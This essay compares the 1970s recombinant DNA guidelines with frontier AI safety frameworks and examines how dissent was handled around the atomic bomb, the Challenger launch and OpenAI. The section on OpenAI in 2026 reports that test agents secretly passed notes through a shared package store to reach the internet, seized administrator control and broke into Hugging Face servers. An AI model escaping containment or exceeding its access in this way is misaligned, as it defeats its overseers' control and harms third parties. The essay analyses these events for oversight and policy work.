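A pause has to end, and the people who called for it then have to decide what work may resume and on what conditions. Molecular biologists went from a voluntary halt in July 1974 to detailed federal guidelines in June 1976. Frontier AI companies have since copied the central idea of requiring stronger safeguards for more dangerous work, but much less of what made laboratories comply.

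### From a worried letter to federal guidelines

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in newborn laboratory animals, to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Biologists call such a combination recombinant DNA. The obvious next step was to put the new molecule into living *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised safety concerns (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). Berg was annoyed at first, but he talked to colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

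The problem soon grew beyond one laboratory. At a conference in 1973, Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to join DNA from any two organisms. Attendees voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote and made public a letter asking the academy to consider the problem and recommend "specific actions or guidelines". The academy set up a committee under Berg.

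In July 1974 Berg's committee published its own letter in three leading journals. Its members asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards better or found a way to contain them. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international conference. They kept the list of postponed experiments short, partly so that other scientists would accept it, and according to Grace, everyone did.

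The conference met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. Scientists came from 15 countries, along with some lawyers and many journalists. Berg and the other organisers doubted that the participants would agree, and planned to issue the recommendations as their own without a vote. But the participants insisted on voting and backed the recommendations overwhelmingly, although James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against. Fear of lawsuits probably increased support, because the law professor Roger Dworkin had explained the evening before what might happen to scientists and their institutions if an experiment hurt someone.

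The recommendations ended the moratorium. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* allowed most experiments to go ahead with suitable safeguards, which would be strictest at first. A few experiments remained off limits, including those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins.

The NIH committee held its first meeting the day after the conference. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) traces what followed. The committee adopted a draft in December 1975. Two months later, NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, invited scientists and members of the public to discuss it, then sent the committee a list of questions based on their comments. He released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976.

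### How the grading worked

The guidelines combined physical containment, which kept organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which used organisms too weak to survive outside it so that an escape would do less harm. Each permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed a stated level of both.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice, as in a hospital's microbiology laboratory |
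| P2 | Special procedures, including safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | More special equipment, and air that flows into the laboratory rather than out |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through built-in gloves |
| EK1 | K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened version, in which the inserted DNA survives outside special laboratory conditions no more than once in 100 million times |
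| EK3 | An EK2 version that has also passed tests in animals or people |

If an accident released 1,000 bacteria that met the EK2 standard, the chance of the inserted DNA surviving in any of them would be at most about 1 in 100,000. But ten litres of dense culture holds roughly 10¹³ bacteria, and the same survival rate would leave about 100,000 survivors. This helps explain why the guidelines generally forbade cultures of more than ten litres if the recombinant DNA was known to make something harmful.

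*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) gives the requirements under this grading for putting bird DNA into *E. coli*. The quickest method was a "shotgun" experiment, in which the biologist cut up all of the bird's DNA and inserted the pieces without knowing what most of them did. Some pieces might carry harmful genes or a hidden virus, so the experiment needed P3 and EK2 containment.

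The requirement fell by one step, to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1, if a biologist first isolated the piece of interest so that it made up at least 99% of the sample by weight, and there was evidence that it contained no harmful genes. A biologist could also start with a shotgun experiment, pick out bacteria that all carried the same piece, and study them thoroughly. If the evidence showed no harmful genes, later work with those bacteria needed only P2 and EK1.

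Experiments with DNA from monkeys and other primates required stricter containment, because primate genes and viruses were more likely to affect people. A shotgun experiment required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977, so in practice the work could happen only in the few laboratories that met the P4 standard.

These grades were educated guesses. Singer described the hazards as "conjectural and speculative". Because of this uncertainty, the guidelines required high containment for DNA that scientists knew little about, and allowed lower containment once they had evidence to justify it.

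### Why laboratories obeyed

Scientists applying for an NIH grant had to make the first estimate of their experiments' hazard and say what containment they would use. A committee at their institution certified the laboratory, and the scientists who reviewed NIH grant applications checked the estimate. If the reviewers disagreed with the applicant, the case could go to the national committee. By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, NASA, the Defense Department and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply the guidelines to scientists they funded.

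Money cannot be the whole explanation, because scientists observed the moratorium even though no funder enforced it. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that the field's small size helped. The halt also lasted only seven months, which probably made it easier to observe. People have more chances to break rules that last for years, and some researchers broke the rules that followed. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for recombinant DNA that NIH had not yet certified. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval, and NIH withdrew some of his funding.

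Private companies did not depend on grants, so they were free to ignore the guidelines unless a law required otherwise. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A few states and towns passed their own rules, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a board of citizens had first studied the question.

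Grace found that the companies apparently never did, and that they followed the rules more rigorously than most universities. They had more money to spend on safety and more to lose from a lawsuit. The threat of legislation gave scientists and companies a reason to show that the existing system worked. But NIH had no power to inspect private laboratories, so the evidence about companies is weaker than that about universities.

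### How the rules loosened

In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. This removed much of the reason for strict containment. NIH still took another 18 months to change the guidelines. It sent a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing.

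The revised guidelines of December 1978 generally lowered the required containment and exempted the experiments that seemed safest. They also brought in more people from outside the field. The national committee had started with 14 members, all scientists. It now had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local committee had to include at least two people with no connection to the institution, to represent the surrounding community.

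Talbot thought the most important change was perhaps a procedure for making further changes. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting, where the committee considered written comments and members of the public could speak. The committee then voted on a recommendation, and a responsible official published the final decision. NIH amended the guidelines in this way about every three months until at least August 1982. By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

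### Whether Asilomar was a success

Berg thought that it was, largely because it was open. He believed that scientists had won trust by drawing attention to dangers in their own work and accepting strict rules, and that they would not have had this trust if someone else had raised the alarm. He also valued the presence of many journalists, which made it hard to portray the meeting as a secret gathering that imposed its conclusions on everyone else. He was less confident that the method would work elsewhere. He thought it suited scientific questions but not moral ones, and that publicly funded scientists needed to find common cause with the public before commercial interests became involved.

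Grace's investigation reached more mixed conclusions. The dangers that prompted the conference turned out to be almost nonexistent, and experts still disagree about whether scientists should have known this in 1975. The clearest benefit was better general laboratory safety, since many newcomers to the field had little training in handling microbes.

She also asked whether the rules would have helped if the danger had been real. If dangerous organisms escaped about once a month and better procedures halved the rate, the rules would prevent half the harm from organisms that cause stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if a single escape could destroy civilisation. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed. Grace doubted that the scientists would have stopped a large part of their field on suspicion alone, because many wanted to continue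 their experiments and some thought it wrong to restrict science at all.

Other critics have objected to the question the scientists chose to answer. The historian Susan Wright argued that they reduced a broad public issue to laboratory safety, on which they were the natural authorities, and so kept control of it. Benjamin Hurlbut, who also studies the history of science, has criticised Asilomar's influence as a model because he says it encourages the idea that scientists should decide which dangers deserve attention, leaving the public to respond afterwards, including through its laws.

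Some of the evidence supports them. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, although one working group called for an international ban on military uses. They invited few experts in public health or the environment. Sheldon Krimsky, another historian of the controversy, noted that the participants mainly discussed experiments they wanted to do and said little about commercial uses. Many participants openly wanted to avoid outside regulation.

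Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, replied that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They are probably right that four days would not have produced an agreement on weapons, business and human heredity as well as containment. The short time explains why the scientists left those subjects out of one meeting, but it did not give them the right to decide that the subjects could wait. Asilomar produced workable rules for laboratories, and someone with wider authority should have taken up the other subjects.

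### The same device in AI companies

An AI company's safety framework ties capability thresholds to safeguards, much as the NIH guidelines tied types of DNA to containment. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, with "AI Safety Levels" loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

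Both kinds of containment have counterparts in AI. Training a model in an environment cut off from the internet resembles physical containment. Removing dangerous material from its training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, resembles biological containment, because it makes the model itself less dangerous if someone steals or misuses it.

AI frameworks differ from the NIH rules in two important ways. First, a biologist could grade an experiment before starting because the source of the DNA was known, but an AI company usually finds out what a model can do by testing it after much of the training is over. Second, NIH required high containment until scientists had evidence of safety, whereas AI frameworks generally add the strongest safeguards only after evidence of danger. Companies have sometimes been more cautious. OpenAI, for example, tightened security because it could not rule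 out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

The table describes the version of Anthropic's policy in force in early December 2026, and the 2025 versions of the other two frameworks.

| Framework | Main thresholds | Who decides | Who may relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | AI that doubles the pace of AI progress; help with making chemical or biological weapons | The company; its Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review of risk reports | The company, which has had no general duty to pause since February 2026 |
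| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | The company's leadership, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | The company, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards; it must say so publicly |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research | Internal governance bodies, which judge a safety case | The company, which presents the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry |

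Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can revise the document. A comparable biology laboratory would set its own containment levels, fund its own research and change the levels when they became inconvenient.

California's SB 53 narrows this freedom a little. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they make an important change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. But a company can still weaken its framework and give its reasons afterward.

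### What companies did with the power to rewrite

#### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required the company to pause if it fell behind on safety. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's acknowledgement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

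The company had already revised smaller rules after failing to meet them. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and it extended the permitted interval from three months to six. In one area, it lacked methods to establish with confidence a safety margin that the policy required, so it had not designed its tests to do so, and it updated the policy to reflect this. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to cover.

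Anthropic judged that the 2024 lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for disclosing them. Some of its changes were reasonable, since rushed tests can be worse than late ones. But an outside reader would have had trouble telling whether the company was fixing a bad rule or excusing itself from a difficult one.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it issued version 3.0 of the policy, without the commitment to pause. The timing suggests a link, but a complete rewrite must have taken longer than two weeks, so the approaching threshold may not have caused the change.

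Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It also argued that pausing alone helps less careful rivals, Shapero reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

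The new version required more openness, including published safety goals and regular reports on the risk from all of the company's released models. *TIME* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its own leaders judged both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. That goes too far, because the policy had always allowed for revisions. But a promise to stop matters only when a company has strong reasons to keep going. Competition was the most predictable of those reasons, and Anthropic gave up the promise under the competitive pressure it was supposed to withstand.

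NIH also relaxed its rules, and Wright argued that pressure from scientists and industry helped bring this about. But NIH officials could point to evidence that the danger was smaller than they had feared, and they invited objections before deciding. Anthropic's main reasons concerned what its competitors and governments were doing. These were reasons to think that pausing alone would achieve little, not that the models had become safer.

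The decision drew criticism as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (TNW) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitments. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and by 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

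The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the statement is hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint. That range also makes the statement harder to interpret, since the signers may have wanted different things from Anthropic. The statement shows that violating trust can damage a company's reputation. As a penalty, though, it came nine months late, and nobody could have predicted how severe it would be.

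On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document dated the day before said the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements could be true, because the company based its later decision on what it expected from future models. An honest early warning like this is cautious and useful, but it also shows how much room for judgement the threshold leaves.

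On 30 November, Amodei published an essay revealing a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Evidently, a company can hold back without a binding rule. But outsiders could not have relied on it to do so, and it can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

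Amodei (2026) seems to accept that discretion is not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", but calls for a law that would require risk assessments and audits and limit the pace of development. Such a law would answer Anthropic's objection to acting alone, because it would bind competitors too.

#### OpenAI reorganises its Preparedness team

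A company can also weaken a rule by changing the people who apply it, even if the text stays the same. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face.

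OpenAI denied this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. OpenAI and the newspaper largely agree on the arrangement, in which different senior staff are responsible for different dangers, but disagree about whether it still amounts to a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since joining from Anthropic in February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

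The new arrangement may even work better. Specialists who sit close to the people building a model can notice problems earlier, and a central team's warnings are easy to ignore. OpenAI also slowed its work on Astra in August, after the reorganisation. But TNW fairly points out that outsiders used to know which team was accountable for judging whether a model had reached a critical threshold.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to reflect the abilities of future models. The company was therefore changing both the rule and the people who applied it just as a model approached the highest threshold for the first time. Each change might be sensible on its own, but together they make it very hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI is holding itself to its earlier standard.

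### A checklist for a rule that binds

Anyone who has to judge a safety rule, whether as a regulator, a board member or an employee, can ask four things about it.

- *Does someone else measure the trigger?* A company can run the first tests, as biologists made the first estimate of their own hazards, but an outside body should be able to repeat them and overrule the result. The trigger should be a measurable score and not a phrase such as "significant acceleration". If the result is too uncertain to call, the rule should treat the threshold as crossed.
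- *Does the rule name the person who decides?* It should give the job title of the person who orders a halt and of the person who allows work to resume, and require both to record their reasons. "The company" or "leadership" is too vague, because afterwards nobody can establish who was responsible.
- *Does a breach cost more than compliance?* Losing an NIH grant could end a research programme. Under SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in less than an hour. Losing permission to sell the model for six months would be a much stronger deterrent.
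- *Is there a procedure for changing it?* The company should be able to tighten a rule immediately, but should have to publish any plan to loosen one, wait at least 30 days and answer objections. The looser version should not apply to a model already in training.

A rule for AI research might then apply when an outside evaluator finds that a model completes more than 50% of an agreed set of research tasks without help. The head of safety would have to stop the model's training within 24 hours, and the board's safety committee could restart it only after the evaluator had confirmed that the required safeguards worked. If the company continued training anyway, it could not release the model for six months. The figures are illustrative, and experts would argue about the right ones, but everyone would know beforehand what the company had promised and could check afterwards whether it had complied.

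## Making objections from inside count

A company's own staff work with a model every day, while outside evaluators see it only during testing, so staff are often the first to learn that a test has poor monitoring or that a safeguard has stopped working. But experts can raise a serious objection in time and still change nothing, as atomic scientists found in 1945, rocket engineers in 1986 and two OpenAI employees in 2026.

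### What the atomic scientists asked for in 1945

Many scientists had joined the atomic bomb project because they feared Germany would build one first, but Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton described the committee's findings to staff at the project's Chicago laboratory, and seven scientists there, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a reply.

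Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) were concerned mainly with the postwar world in *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June. They argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead for long, because physicists in other countries already knew the basic science. They thought others might need three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They concluded that lasting safety would require an international agreement, and that other countries would hardly trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and suddenly used it. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The United States might still use it on Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved.

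They also had an argument for readers who thought an agreement impossible. In that case, an arms race would begin as soon as the world saw that the bomb worked, so the United States would gain by putting off that moment while it built up its stockpile.

A Scientific Panel of four physicists (Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi) advised the Interim Committee. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they acknowledged that their fellow scientists disagreed with one another. They recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. But they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that they had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems.

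The disclaimer was honest, but it is hard to reconcile with the advice. Physicists could say whether a demonstration would work technically, but the panel also judged whether it would persuade Japan's leaders to surrender, which was a political and military question. The Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June, according to a history held by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

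#### The Chicago poll

In July, at Compton's suggestion, Farrington Daniels had section chiefs at the Chicago laboratory show some of their staff five options. About two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled voted. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at the lowest cost in American forces' lives | 23 | 15% |
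| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly, but do not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The second and third options, which both called for a demonstration followed by another chance to surrender, together received 72%. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a senior army officer on the project, instead added the first two options and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. The wording allowed both readings, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty bay or over a naval base. Nichols told his superior, General Leslie Groves, that the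 scientists generally supported the existing plans, but those plans did not include the further chance to surrender that most voters wanted.

#### Szilard's petition

Leó Szilard had helped write the Franck Report, but he also wanted a moral argument to reach President Harry Truman. That spring he had tried to reach Truman through James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to pass on his memorandum. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, Szilard asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities himself before deciding.

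Sixty-nine colleagues in Chicago signed Szilard's petition with him. A separate version gathered signatures at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until the army stopped it as a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating the petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes Teller's later account, in which Oppenheimer argued that scientists knew too little to meddle in politics. Oppenheimer had signed the panel's advice on using the bomb only a month earlier.

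Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Gest, who had signed it at Oak Ridge, later searched the archives and traced its route in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. On 19 July Szilard gave it to Compton in a sealed envelope, which he wanted opened only by the person authorised to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July, the day the army issued the order to drop the bombs. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, and Stimson's staff put it in a secret file. The first bomb destroyed Hiroshima five days later. Gest found no sign that Truman ever saw the petition.

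### Why nobody had to answer them

Groves told most workers only what their own jobs required, so relatively few knew enough to consider signing a petition. Secrecy also deprived the scientists of outside allies. Franck and colleagues thought the American public might oppose being the first to use such a weapon, but they could not legally tell the public that it existed. After the war Szilard tried to publish his petition, but Groves had it classified as secret again, and it stayed secret until 1958. An officer told Szilard that publishing it might lead readers to conclude there had been dissension in the project.

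Each objection also passed through people who had reason to reject it. Compton forwarded the Franck Report with a note on what he thought it omitted, chiefly the lives that using the bomb might save. He then sat on the panel that rejected its main proposal, and later took charge of Szilard's petition. Groves was openly hostile. On 4 July, while Szilard was still gathering signatures, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask about a meeting with Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, 1945).

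By then the decision was well advanced. The Interim Committee had made its recommendation ten days before the Franck Report. Captain Gordon Arneson, who kept the committee's records, wrote in a 1946 memorandum that officials had not forwarded the petition because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the president was abroad, and the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel. But officials had chosen the panel's members, and only 15% of the Chicago voters had picked the option closest to its advice. Scientists at Los Alamos, who were not polled, might have voted differently.

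The petition might have failed even if Truman had read it. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, opposed using the bomb without warning. He got a meeting with Truman and argued that an invasion of Japan would be unnecessary, apparently without effect. Truman later told an adviser that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Officials could also have argued that the petition's main condition had been met, because the Allies published surrender terms on 26 July and Japan did not accept them, though the terms did not mention the atomic bomb or the emperor's future.

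Dissent rights can ensure that whoever decides has read the objection and must give reasons for rejecting it, though they cannot guarantee that the dissenters will win. The closest thing to a reply is Arneson's memorandum, which he wrote for the files nine months after the war.

Some of the scientists who signed Szilard's petition were probably punished for it. Lists in the same file as the petition sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and give the dates on which many of them left the project. Few worked on weapons after the war, though some still objected to the work and would not have wanted to.

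### The night before the *Challenger* launch

The Morton Thiokol engineers who opposed launching the Space Shuttle *Challenger* could speak directly to NASA. Their company made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and hot gas had damaged these seals on several flights. In a July 1985 memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told his managers that unless they made the problem their first priority, they stood "in jeopardy of losing a flight".

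On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the launch, Thiokol's engineers presented their evidence to NASA by telephone. Rubber seals take longer to spring back and close a gap when they are cold. The coldest seals on any previous flight had been 53°F (12°C), and the engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm. NASA officials attacked the data. They said afterwards that it "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

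Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. Jerry Mason, the general manager, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch over their engineers' objections.

The data did have gaps, since seals had also suffered damage on a warm day. But the engineers had better evidence than they showed. They concentrated on flights with damage, which hid the pattern. All four earlier flights with seals at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the case, because the 63°F cutoff came from looking at the results, but it would still have been a strong reason to wait.

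The engineers should not have needed such a calculation. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were safe to fly, but that night its engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. This reversal matters most when the evidence is weak, because putting the burden of proof on those who object means that poor data leads to a launch instead of a delay. In testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Mulloy called the engineers' version of the evening misleading at best.

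The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in her 1996 study of the launch that managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the seals. When it did, in 1981, engineers studied the damage, decided that there was enough margin and kept flying. After each later case they accepted a little more damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in it for years, so on the evening before the launch they were arguing against their own earlier conclusions. They were also relying partly on intuition, in an organisation that trusted numbers.

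Vaughan's account explains the reversed burden of proof better than a story about reckless managers, because flying with damaged seals had become normal and stopping needed a special reason. It is less persuasive as a defence of what happened next. The Thiokol managers' written recommendation did not mention that their engineers still objected. William Lucas, who headed NASA's propulsion centre, knew of Thiokol's concerns but said the "reporting chain" did not require him to pass them on. Even after the accident, he told reporters he did not consider the process flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*.

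The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that those who made the final decision did not know about the initial advice against launching below 53°F, or that the engineers still opposed the launch. It concluded that they would very probably not have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Better access to the decision-makers might therefore have saved the crew, whereas in 1945 it would probably have made little difference.

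### The warnings at OpenAI in 2026

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no further security measures followed. This account comes from a New York Times report carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

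The tests measured how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) could break into computer systems. OpenAI ran the agents in closed environments, and most were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and they used these notes to exchange ways of getting onto the internet. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI listed several occasions when its staff or monitoring tools had detected a problem.

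| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July incident did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the message board to move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
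| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package store | Staff rebuilt the store, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert led responders back to the same tests | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

The main attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, two weeks after on-call staff let the test continue. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

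The emails and these signals point to different failures. Executives received the emails and chose speed. In May, the people who saw the message board did not convey its importance to those who later had to act on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this to a gap in understanding at the time and says the company is still reviewing its procedures. The July response also resembles what Vaughan described at NASA. Staff repaired the flaw they had found and resumed testing without asking whether agents that had escaped once would look for another way to escape.

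OpenAI's technical report gives the employees some support, because it concludes that the safeguards in the company's public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If the employees were asking for comparable monitoring during tests, the company could have caught the attack much sooner by acting on their warning. Without the full emails, outsiders cannot tell how closely the warning matched what went wrong.

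A company spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged the company needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. Having channels does not answer the complaint, since the two employees had already reached top executives. In August OpenAI had promised rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a test. Its published plan for handling incidents offers no appeal to an employee whose warning an executive rejects.

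Reaching the board may not be enough either. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and directors since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They complained, for example, that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many unrelated projects. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. In August 2026, after the attack made the problem impossible to ignore, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

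### What whistleblower law would have done

California's SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to state or federal authorities, or to someone in the company with authority over them or the problem. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

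The two employees at OpenAI might not have qualified. It is hard to argue in advance that poor monitoring of a test poses a danger on that scale, and a software engineer who noticed it might not have had a covered job. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and tell officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. These requirements would have created a record that the board could not easily overlook, but a quarterly summary could have arrived long after the attack.

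The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. An organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A whistleblower may go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But the directive mainly covers breaches of law, so it gives little help to someone reporting a danger that no law forbids. It is also unclear how far it would protect an employee in San Francisco.

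A pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also protect those who report security lapses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, a risk OpenAI's staff had worried about for years. Someone who lost a job for reporting could win reinstatement and double the lost pay.

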